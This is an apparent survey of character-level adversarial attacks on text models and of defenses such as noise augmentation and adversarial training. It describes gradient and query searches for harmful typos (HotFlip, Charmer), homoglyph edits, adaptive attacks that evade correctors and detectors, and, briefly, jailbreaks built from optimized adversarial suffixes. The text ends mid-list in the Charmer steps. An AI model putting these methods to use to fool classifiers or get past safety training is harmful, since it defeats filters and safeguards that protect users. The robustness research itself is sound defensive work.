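# Defenses for text models against typos and other character-level attacks

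## What character-level attacks are and how robustness is measured

A character-level attack changes individual characters in a text so that a model misinterprets it but people can still read it easily. The targets are text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as "spam" or "positive review", and large language models, which generate text. Some defenses train the model on damaged text, and others clean or recode the text before the model reads it. Still others change how the text is split into units, or prove that a limited number of edits cannot change the model's answer. A defense's measured robustness depends on which edits the attacker may make and which accuracy is reported.

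*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review sentence, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a sentiment classifier labels as positive. Swapping two letters, so that "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful", changes the label to negative, as does dropping the "o" from "downbeat". On the full test set, the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model that was then among the best at this task, fell from 90.3% to 45.8% when the attacker could choose one edit per review. Random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. Accuracy was 64.1% when the attacker could only swap letters, and 24.6% with two edits of any kind. Human readers judged that 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment.

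Models have improved a lot since, but typos still make them less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a random keyboard typo into one word in ten on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and arithmetic. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and in its thinking mode from 90.5% to 75.8%. These figures are rough because the runs used only 100 questions per task. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report a milder effect for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost about 2% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from typos alone. The tasks differ, so the two results do not show which model is more robust.

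### Why a typo harms a model

Most language models process text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each its number in the vocabulary. The model then looks up the token's vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token in training. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common way to build the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. A tokenizer trained on web text full of the typo "teh" may give "teh" its own token.

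The effect of a typo depends on the model's vocabulary. An older word-level model has a vocabulary of whole words and replaces any other string with a single out-of-vocabulary placeholder. If "beautiful" carried the sentiment of a review, misspelling it as "beuatiful" removes that sentiment from the input. A subword model can build any string from smaller pieces, but a typo can split a word into unusual ones. GPT-4o's tokenizer has one token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model has learned far less about those fragments in that order than about "doctor".

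Models can split correctly spelled words too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that *Phi-3.5-mini-instruct* may split "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". It also found that models generally do better on texts in which no word is split, but this comparison is only suggestive because texts with split words also tend to contain rarer words.

A more direct test comes from Zhu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the broken words do the damage or merely the longer prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 school mathematics problems in several versions:

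- Clean problems, averaging 59 tokens, gave 69.4% accuracy.
- Filler such as "um" raised the length to 63 tokens and left accuracy at 68.6%.
- Neutral padding words, at 62 tokens, gave 66.2%.
- Keyboard slips, also at 62 tokens, gave 64.2%.

So length alone has little effect. But swapped letters fragmented the words as much as keyboard slips did, and accuracy stayed at 68.2%, which the fragmentation explanation does not predict. The gaps are also far smaller than in the main experiment, where the same model's accuracy dropped to 51.8% under slips and 42.0% under swaps. A regression over 4,160 examples gives the explanation better support, because fragmentation was the strongest single predictor that a right answer would turn wrong.

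Fragmentation cannot explain every failure, because some typos produce another real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly, even though each word has its own token.

Pruthi and colleagues found that BERT, a subword model, lost more accuracy than a word-level classifier when an attacker chose one edit, even though subword models still see part of the damaged word. The word-level classifier fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, and a classifier that read single characters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. The word-level model replaces almost every misspelling of "beautiful" with the same placeholder, so trying different misspellings rarely helps the attacker, whereas each one gives the other two models a different input.

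### Kinds of edit and edit distance

Four kinds of typo recur throughout the literature: replacing, inserting, deleting and transposing characters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) attributes them to slips in typing. A finger hits a neighbouring key instead of the right one (replacement), hits both (insertion) or misses the key (deletion), or two hands slightly out of step type two letters in the wrong order (transposition). Attackers can also make edits that nobody makes by accident, especially swapping in homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as Latin and Cyrillic "o". They can also insert a space in the middle of a word.

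| Edit | "doctor" becomes | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | docttor | 1 |
| Deletion | docor | 1 |
| Substitution | doctar | 1 |
| Keyboard slip (substitution by a neighbouring key) | doctir | 1 |
| Swap of neighbours | doctro | 2 |
| Look-alike | dоctor, with a Cyrillic first "о" | 1 |
| Added space | doc tor | 1 |

The last column gives the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the usual measure of how much a text has changed. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" and at distance 2 from "Haloo".

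One can compute it from the front of the strings. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both begin with the same character, drop that character from both and go on. Otherwise, writing S⁻ for S without its first character,

d(S, T) = 1 + min{ d(S⁻, T), d(S, T⁻), d(S⁻, T⁻) }

where the three options stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution.

Swapping two adjacent characters, as in changing "doctor" to "doctro", takes two Levenshtein edits because both positions change. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) and many studies of typos count such a swap as one edit. This matters when comparing guarantees, because a proof that covers every string at Levenshtein distance 1 does not cover swaps of adjacent characters.

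### Clean, attack, robust and certified accuracy

Before anyone can measure robustness, they have to fix the attack surface, the set of changes that the attacker may make. Write B(x) for all the variants of a text x that the attack surface permits, including x itself. Let c(x′) be 1 if the model gives the variant x′ the correct label and 0 if it does not. The definitions of Jones and colleagues then come to this, with each average running over the test examples:

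- **Clean accuracy** = average of c(x). The model reads the unaltered text.
- **Attack accuracy** = average of c(a(x)), where a(x) is the one variant in B(x) that a particular attack produces.
- **Robust accuracy** = average of the minimum of c(x′) over all x′ in B(x). An example counts only if the model is right on every permitted variant.
- **Certified accuracy** = average of v(x), where v(x) is 1 only if there is a proof that the model is right on every variant in B(x).

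Attack accuracy can only overstate robustness. The attack's output a(x) is one member of B(x), and the minimum over a set is never larger than the value at one member. This holds for each example and therefore for the average. A model may fail on some variant that the attack never tried, and attack accuracy will still count the example as a success. Certified accuracy errs the other way, since a model can be right on every variant without anyone being able to prove it. Hence

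certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 reviews right, an attack flips 30 of those, and a proof guarantees that 20 stay correct under any allowed edit. Clean accuracy is 90%, attack accuracy is 60%, certified accuracy is 20%, and robust accuracy is between 20% and 60%. If a new attack flips 45 reviews, the upper limit drops to 45%, though the classifier has not changed. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack flips. It is 33% for the first attack and 50% for the second.

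Attacks can differ widely in strength. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran several on the same BERT model, which classifies film reviews. TextBugger, an older method, changed the model's prediction on 68% of the reviews it had classified correctly, using about six edits on average. Their own attack, Charmer, tests the most promising positions at each step and keeps the most damaging edit. Allowed up to ten edits per review, it changed the prediction on all of them, with an average of 1.5. Testing with TextBugger alone would therefore have suggested that the model withstands attack on nearly a third of these reviews.

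Robust accuracy can sometimes be computed exactly. Pruthi and colleagues allowed one edit per review, inside a word of at least four letters, and tried every such edit until one worked, so their 45.8% is the exact robust accuracy for that small attack surface. For two edits, they kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second, so 24.6% is an upper bound. Jones and colleagues get exact figures for far larger attack surfaces by giving a word and its typos the same code, which leaves few distinct inputs to check.

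### Random typos and chosen typos

Robust accuracy measures the worst case, but much of the evidence on current models comes from adding typos at random and averaging the results. Average accuracy over random variants is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an average is never below the minimum, but the bound is usually loose.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared random typos with adversarially chosen ones in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*. Their attack finds important words using the model's gradients, which indicate how strongly each word influences the output. It tries a batch of ordinary typos on those words, keeps the one that most raises the probability of an unhelpful reply, and repeats. Random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points over three reasoning benchmarks, while four chosen typos lowered it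 by 11.9. On the mathematics problems alone, eight chosen typos lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 19.2%.

Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights, but the attacker doesn't need the target's weights. Typos chosen against Mistral-7B lowered the larger Vicuna-33B's score by 9.7 points, while random typos lowered it by 0.6. All these models are several generations old, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how today's models would perform. But a small loss under random typos can hide a large one under chosen typos, and this point about testing methods still applies.

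Random tests are useful because most typos in real prompts are accidents. A fixed set of misspelled texts also allows models to be compared on identical inputs. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses web text that was corrupted once and then kept unchanged, and explicitly distinguishes this from an attack optimized separately for each model.

Such tests also show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on recognizing what a user wants. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used 500 requests and a single random draw of typos, so a repeat would probably give a different ratio.

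### How fast the attack surface grows

Finding the worst case by trying every variant is infeasible for anything longer than a phrase. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in each word (an insertion, deletion, substitution or swap) as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants.

The count is easy to reproduce. "Movie" has three inner letters. There are four gaps in which to insert one of 26 letters, which makes 104 insertions, but three of these duplicate others (doubling the "v" gives the same string whether the new letter goes before or after the old one), so 101 remain. Substitutions add 3 × 25 = 75, deletions 3 and swaps 2. With the unaltered word the total is 182. In general a word with m inner letters, none of them doubled, has 52m + 26 variants, which gives 78 for "the" and for "was" and 390 for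 "miserable". The attacker chooses for each word independently, so the numbers multiply:

78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320.

That is four words. Under this rule, each film review in the standard test set has about 10⁹⁷ variants on average. If the attacker may alter at most two words per review, as in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, the average falls to about 5 million.

Other researchers limit the total number of edits and let them fall anywhere. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that a text of n characters over an alphabet of size A has at most (A + 1)(2n + 1) variants within one Levenshtein edit, because each of the n characters and n + 1 gaps can be filled with any character of the alphabet or left empty. For 100 characters, with an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, the bound is 5,628. Each further edit multiplies it by at least the same number, so for five edits it is above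 10¹⁸. These are too many variants to test one by one, so an evaluator has to search for harmful ones and accept an upper bound on robustness, prove something about all of them at once, or build the system so that it maps most of them to the same input.

### Attackers who know the defense, and jailbreaks

People were misspelling words to get past automated systems before neural language models existed. Pruthi and colleagues mention spammers, who alter words to get past email filters while keeping the message readable, and online communities that do the same to avoid automated censorship. These people watch what gets through and adjust. Security researchers call an attacker adaptive if they know which defense is in place and design the attack against it. For instance, if a system corrects spelling first, an adaptive attacker looks for misspellings that the corrector turns into the wrong word.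 If a defense is tested only against attacks designed before it existed, its measured accuracy may be much higher than its accuracy against an adaptive attacker.

Attacks on chatbots often have a different aim. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it should refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. One way to build a jailbreak is to append an adversarial suffix, a string that a program has optimized, character by character or token by token, until the model complies. The suffix can look like gibberish because it doesn't have to fool a human reader, so a small edit distance is no longer a natural limit on the attacker. For jailbreaks, the attack success rate instead means the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

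## Training on randomly corrupted text

The simplest defense against typos is to put typos into the training data. This is a form of data augmentation, which means training on extra, randomly changed copies of the data. It needs no new component, and the finished model runs as fast as before because all the extra work happens during training.

### The procedure

For a text classifier, the steps are:

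1. Choose the kinds of edit, such as deletions and swaps.
2. Choose a rate, such as one edit per sentence or one damaged word in ten.
3. Apply random edits to a copy of each training example.
4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
5. Train on the originals and the copies together.

For example, a positive film review appears in the training data once as written and once with "beautiful" spelled "beautful", labeled "positive" both times. In machine translation, the corrupted sentence keeps the clean sentence's translation as its target.

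The kinds of edit matter most, as the translation experiments below show. The edit rate matters too, as does whether the trainer adds the corrupted copies to the clean examples or uses them instead. The trainer can also corrupt the data once and reuse it, or draw new edits on every pass so that the model rarely trains on the same misspelling twice.

Step 4 assumes that the old label still fits. If the edits are so heavy that nobody could read the sentence, its label is close to a wrong one, and wrong labels do far more harm than typos. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the effects of both when fine-tuning language models. Typos in the training data mostly raised accuracy a little, while giving 40% of the examples a wrong label lowered it by 21% on average.

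### How far robustness carries over to other typos

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether a model trained on one kind of noise also copes with others. They translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, with a model that builds its representation of each word from short patterns of letters. They used five kinds of noise:

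- **Swap:** one in each word, between inner letters ("noise" becomes "nosie").
- **Inner shuffle:** put all letters except the first and last in random order.
- **Full shuffle:** put all letters in random order ("iones").
- **Keyboard slip:** one in each word ("noide").
- **Human errors:** replace a word by a misspelling that people really made, taken from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' texts. About 40 to 50% of the words had such a misspelling on record.

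For each kind of noise, they replaced the whole training set with a noisy version of the same size. The table gives BLEU scores for French, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. It leaves out the inner shuffle.

| Trained on | Clean text | Swaps | Full shuffles | Keyboard slips | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
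| Swaps | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Full shuffles | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mix of the last three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model handled the type of noise it was trained on, but usually few other types. Training on full shuffles also prepared a model for swaps, which makes sense because a swap is a mild shuffle, but the reverse was not true. None of the three artificial types of noise in the table helped with human errors.

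Training on human errors did help with human errors, but it lowered the score on clean text by almost 14 points. Some of the improvement on human errors is probably memorization, because the training and test errors came from the same list. That list held fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the model had already seen many of the test misspellings.

The mixture worked on everything in the table but lowered scores on clean text by 5.6 points in French, 3.5 in German and 4.7 in Czech. It worked only because it included human errors. A mixture of just full shuffles and keyboard slips scored 18.7 on human errors, barely above the undefended model.

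Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German errors to find out why. Roughly a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters. All four artificial noises preserve word length, so training on them provides no examples of words with missing letters.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added the missing edits. Their recipe leaves each word alone with 60% probability and otherwise applies a deletion, an insertion, a substitution or a swap, each with 10% probability. It draws new edits on every pass through the data. The model never saw human errors in training, yet it translated them much better:

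| Source language | Words misspelled in the noisy test | BLEU on noisy text, before and after | BLEU on clean text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39% | 12.5 → 23.3 | 34.2 → 33.5 |
| French | 54% | 11.5 → 19.4 | 39.6 → 39.9 |
| Czech | 25% | 16.6 → 18.9 | 27.5 → 27.1 |

Artificial noise can prepare a model for real typos with almost no loss in quality on clean text, if it includes the right edits. Deletions mattered most. When Karpukhin and colleagues dropped them from the German mixture, the score on human errors fell from 23.3 to 15.0, while dropping swaps lowered it by only 0.3 points. Substitutions didn't help on their own but added about 3 points as part of the mixture. The recipe also differs from the earlier one in using a lower noise rate and fresh edits, which may explain some of the improvement.

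The gains depend on how damaged the text is. Noise training added 0.2 points when only 2.4% of the German words had errors. It also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where misspellings are fairly rare and the difficulty comes more from slang, new words and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique".

### Why random noise fails against chosen edits

Pruthi and colleagues tested augmentation against edits chosen by an attacker. They further trained their BERT film review classifier after adding one randomly misspelled copy of each training review. Accuracy on clean reviews barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.2%. With one chosen edit, accuracy fell to 41.0%, worse than the 45.8% of the classifier without augmentation. With two edits, it was 15.8%, compared with 24.6% without augmentation.

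The results by kind of edit help explain this:

| The attacker may only | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap letters | 64.1% | 68.3% |
| Delete a letter | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Hit a neighbouring key | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| Insert a letter | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| Do any of these | 45.8% | 41.0% |

Augmentation helped a little against three of the four types of edit, but made things slightly worse against inserted letters. Insertion was already the most damaging edit, so an attacker who can choose among the four will mostly insert letters.

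Jones and colleagues trained BERT with four randomly corrupted copies of each example and tested it against a much stronger attacker, who may make one edit in every word. Averaged over six language tasks, augmentation raised accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 12.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 83.1%. Results varied widely by task, with accuracy under attack rising from 0.7% to 15.4% on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) but falling from 10.0% to 1.0% on MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing). The attack tested only a small sample of the possible misspellings, so true robust accuracy may be lower.

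Both results occur because random copies cover so few of the possible attacks. Four copies of a review show the model only four of the roughly 10⁹⁷ variants possible under the rule of Jones and colleagues.

Pruthi and colleagues found that learning one misspelling doesn't teach a model all the others. Their augmented classifier had a low error on its training data but failed when the attacker misspelled words it had not seen misspelled before. The tokenizer is probably part of the reason, since it can split two misspellings of the same word into entirely different tokens.

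There is also a purely statistical problem, because random noise trains the model for the average variant and not for the worst one. Suppose a review has 3,000 one-edit variants and the model gets each one wrong with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. It is then right on 99.9% of random typos, but the probability that it is right on all 3,000 is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Even with an error rate ten times lower, an attacker who can try every variant would succeed on about a quarter of such reviews. Real errors are not independent, because some reviews are easy and others are borderline, so robust accuracy will usually be higher than this estimate implies. But the estimate explains how a model can look almost perfect on random typos and still fail against an attacker who tries many variants.

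The choice of replacement matters even when the place and number of edits stay the same, so attackers don't do more damage simply because they edit more important words. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an attack replace up to 30% of the tokens in a text, using the model's gradients to pick harmful replacements, and then put random tokens in the same positions. They measured the model's loss, which is higher the less probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next. For GPT-2, the loss was 3.9 on clean text, 8.5 with random replacements and 11.0 with chosen ones. Chosen replacements were also worse for the other five models they tested. However, the experiment replaced whole tokens, not single letters.

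Training on edits that someone has searched for, instead of random ones, is an obvious response and a separate defense.

### What typos still cost language models

Large language models learn from web text, which is full of typos, so in a sense they have all been trained on noisy text already. There is some evidence that this helps. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduced MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors using each language's keyboard layout. Gemma-3-4B performed better with these typos than with random edits of the same four kinds. When 70% of the words contained typos, it solved 38.8% of school mathematics problems with MulTypo and 12.0% with random edits.

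The natural explanation for the gap is that the model had seen realistic typos before, but something specific to the mathematics problems probably adds to it. Familiarity with typos should help on other tasks too, and the gap there was much smaller (61.9% against 56.2% in reading comprehension, for example).

Realistic typos still hurt performance. The same study tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly fell when a tenth of the words had typos. Accuracy in mathematics fell more, with Gemma's dropping from about 48% to 33% when 40% of the words had typos. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but did not make them more robust to typos, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make them more robust either.

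The loss also depends on the language. This table gives the share of its clean score that each family lost with typos in a tenth of the words:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% (a gain) | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
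| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Languages in the Latin alphabet generally lost less, most likely because the models saw more text in them. But the amount of text can't fully explain the results for Russian, which is common on the web. Not all languages had the same tasks, so small differences in the table mean little.

#### Typos inside Korean syllables

Most studies miss typos that change the letters inside a Korean syllable. People type Korean letters, called jamo, one at a time, and the letters combine into blocks of one syllable each. Dropping the last consonant of "감" gives "가", another valid syllable, while typing the letters in the wrong order can break the block into loose jamo.

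Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put such typos into 35,030 Korean exam questions but left the answer choices intact. They corrupted between 5% and 25% of the syllables and tested four models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell steadily as the corruption rate rose. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean-English model, lost the most accuracy, dropping 10.0 percentage points at the 25% rate.

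Missing spaces, however, did almost no harm. Averaged over all rates, they lowered the same model's accuracy from 47.2% to 46.9%, while jamo in the wrong order lowered it to 41.4%. Missing spaces were also the most common error in a large collection of real Korean typing mistakes, appearing in 43.5% of the keyboard errors, while wrongly ordered jamo appeared in only 3.9%. Typical Korean typos are therefore less harmful than the worst results suggest, but an attacker would choose the harmful kind.

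#### Do larger models need the training less?

Larger models do better on damaged text mainly because they do better on all text. In the multilingual study, typos in a tenth of the words cost the smallest and largest Gemma models about 2.3 percentage points each. That was 9.9% of the clean score for the smallest models and only 3.7% for the largest, because the smallest started from a much lower score. OLMo shows the same pattern. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7% of their clean score, which is more percentage points for the larger one.

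In the Korean study, the larger of the two EXAONE models lost more accuracy than the smaller one when the jamo were out of order (5.8 points against 3.5, averaged over all rates). Lee and Lee also tested two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, and both lost accuracy to jamo typos. GPT-5.4, a frontier model, lost nine points to random keyboard typos in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Larger models are therefore not necessarily more robust, although a user who only cares about getting the right answer should still prefer the larger model.

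Many people run large models in compressed form. Quantization, for example, compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models more fragile by adding 15 kinds of noise to trivia questions, from typos to emoji and slang. The 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B stayed close to the original in accuracy, but compression to 2 bits did much more damage. For a given amount of memory, 4-bit models were the most accurate on noisy questions, so compressing a large model to 4 bits is better than running a small one uncompressed.

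One drawback of the larger models in this study was that their uncertainty on noisy questions predicted less reliably than the smaller models' whether their answers were right. Ayadi and colleagues averaged these comparisons over all 15 kinds of noise, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from typos.

#### What happens inside the network

Chan and colleagues also traced how damaged text changes a model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They compared six kinds of damage in GPT-2, including typos, synonyms and shuffled tokens. Random character changes and keyboard typos moved the activations furthest from those for the clean text. Hitting the wrong key for 5% of the characters raised the loss from 3.9 to 5.9, while replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones raised it only to 4.8. Part of the reason is that typos in 5% of characters affect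 far more than 5% of words. A five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one.

The comparison of activations has a weakness, acknowledged in the study. A typo often splits a word into more tokens, which shifts all later tokens. The fiftieth token of the damaged text may then belong to a different word from the fiftieth token of the clean text, and the activations would differ even if the model handled both texts equally well.

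Lee and Lee examined whether typos affect a model's activations in the same way as questions it can't answer. They found that typos shift the activations in a direction of their own, whether or not the model answers correctly. A simple linear classifier could use this shift to detect typos, including kinds it had not trained on. Given one damaged and one clean question, it would rank the damaged one as more likely to contain typos about 90 to 94% of the time.

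### Noise training and other remedies for language models

Typos in web text have not made language models robust, so one can train them further on text with many more typos. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) did this for several models, updating only their upper layers. It measured how much character noise in the input changed a model's predictions, using a distance that is 0 if they don't change. At a noise level of 10%, further training cut the average distance from 0.30 to 0.17. The distance for replaced words was already 0.17 before this training and barely changed.

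The accuracy results matter more than the stability results, because a stable prediction can still be wrong. Fine-tuning on noisy text improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 13% when it sorted news articles by topic at a noise level of 30%. Because the model is small and the text was very noisy, this result is weak evidence of how much a large model would gain on text with an occasional typo.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* tested models that turn sentences into vectors for search and comparison, and found that training on character noise helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected equally well against character noise and also kept the models robust to changed words. This matches what Belinkov and Bisk found for translation years earlier. A related method, BPE-dropout, randomly varies how words are split into tokens during training,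 which exposes the model to unusual fragments without changing any letters.

It is less clear whether noisy fine-tuning helps small models more than large ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared model sizes across several kinds of noise, including wrong labels. Noise affected smaller models more in classification and translation, but larger ones more in question answering.

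Retraining is not always possible, and Lee and Lee tried several remedies that leave the model unchanged. Warning the model that the question might contain typos made little difference on the exam questions, but on a set of mathematics problems without typos, it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 34.0% to 18.0%. Running a Korean grammar corrector first did not reliably help either.

Asking the model to reason step by step before answering worked best. For A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model, it raised accuracy on questions with wrongly ordered jamo from 46.2% to 52.1%. But it raised accuracy on clean questions more, from 49.5% to 57.1%. So reasoning made the model better at the exam but not more robust, since the gap between clean and damaged questions grew from 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points.

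Reasoning also takes many more tokens, so Lee and Lee asked for step-by-step reasoning only when their detector found signs of typos in the model's activations. This used about 37% fewer output tokens than reasoning on every question and kept most of the gain on questions with jamo typos. Accuracy on clean questions was never lower than with direct answers.

The method can make a model look more robust than it is. With the detector, A.X-3.1-Light scored 51.0% on questions with wrongly ordered jamo and 49.6% on clean ones, because the extra reasoning went mostly to the damaged questions. A fairer baseline is to use extra reasoning on the same number of questions, chosen at random. Compared with this baseline, the detector made almost no difference at the lowest typo rate and added 0.8 to 2.3 points at the highest.

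The detector needs access to the model's activations, so users who reach a model only through a company's interface can't add it themselves. Lee and Lee also tested it only on random typos. An adaptive attacker would look for typos that mislead the model without setting off the detector, which isn't trained to catch them.

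## Training on the worst edits an attacker can find

Adversarial training replaces the random typos in the training data with the most harmful ones that a search can find. It is a leading defense for image classifiers, but harmful edits are harder to find in text than in images, so text versions rely on shortcuts in the search, and how well they work depends heavily on which shortcut they use.

### The objective

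Ordinary training looks for the model weights θ with the lowest average loss L, which measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the correct label y. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the worst permitted variant of each text:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

B(x) is again the set of all variants that the attack surface permits. Training on random typos has the same outer minimization, but it draws x′ at random instead of searching for the x′ that maximizes the loss.

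Each training step alternates between the two problems:

1. Keep the weights fixed and search for the variant of each text with the highest loss.
2. Keep those variants fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

The search has to start again at every training step, because the worst edits for the old weights may be harmless for the new ones. If the search misses the worst edits, training lowers the loss on milder ones, and a more thorough attacker can still succeed.

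Searching for the worst edits takes little compute for images. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can use the gradient to change every pixel slightly in a harmful direction at once. Characters are discrete, so there is no small step from "a" to "b". Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that finding the worst edits to a text is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which means no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

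They also extend their bound on the number of variants from one edit to k edits. For a text of n characters and an alphabet of A characters,

If an attacker can insert, delete or substitute up to k characters in a text of n characters, using an alphabet of A ≥ 2 characters, the number of strings the attacker can produce is bounded as follows: (Aᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (A − 1) ≤ number of strings ≤ (A + 1)ᵏ × (2n + 1) × (2n + 3) × … × (2n + 2k − 1).

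The upper bound multiplies the number of choices for each edit. Each edit can add up to two positions, because an insertion makes the text one character longer. The lower bound counts only the strings made by adding up to k characters at the front.

For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 27, the upper bound rises from 5,628 strings for one edit to about 32 million for two. The upper bound counts some strings more than once, but even the lower bound reaches 15 million at five edits. Trying every string would therefore take thousands of model runs per text in every training step for one edit, and is impractical for several.

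### Searching with gradients: HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of these runs by estimating the effect of every substitution at once. It needs a character-level model, which reads each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing "a" with "b" moves the 1 to another place in the list.

One run of the model and one gradient computation give a slope g(c) for each character c at each position, which approximates how fast the loss rises as that entry of the list increases. The estimated effect of replacing "a" with "b" is then

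g(b) − g(a),

and the attacker picks the position and letter with the largest value. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one letter to the other. An insertion shifts the rest of the word to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a chain of substitutions, and it handles deletions similarly. To combine several edits, it keeps the ten most promising partial attacks at each stage and extends them.

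Changing a single character can be enough to make a classifier mislabel a text. In a news item about Soweto's 100th birthday, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence.

For adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues simplified the search further. They replaced 20% of the characters in each training text, choosing all the substitutions from a single gradient computation. They left out insertions and deletions because these take several times longer to generate. The classifier sorted news articles into four topics, and the test attacker could change up to 10% of the characters:

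| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.2% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.6% |
| With harmful noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.4% |
| With HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.3% |

Training on harmful edits found by search worked much better than training on random ones, and it slightly lowered the error on clean text. But the attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test attacker's slower and more thorough search. The test used only substitutions, so it gives no evidence about insertions, which did the most damage in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments.

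HotFlip does not carry over directly to subword models such as BERT, which have no gradient for individual letters because they never read them.

### Searching with queries: Charmer

Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, works on any classifier that returns a score for each label. It makes one edit at a time:

1. List all positions where an edit could go. "Hello" has 11, which are its five letters and the six gaps before, between and after them.
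2. Put a space at each position in turn, or delete the space if there already is one. Run the model each time and record the loss.
3. Keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
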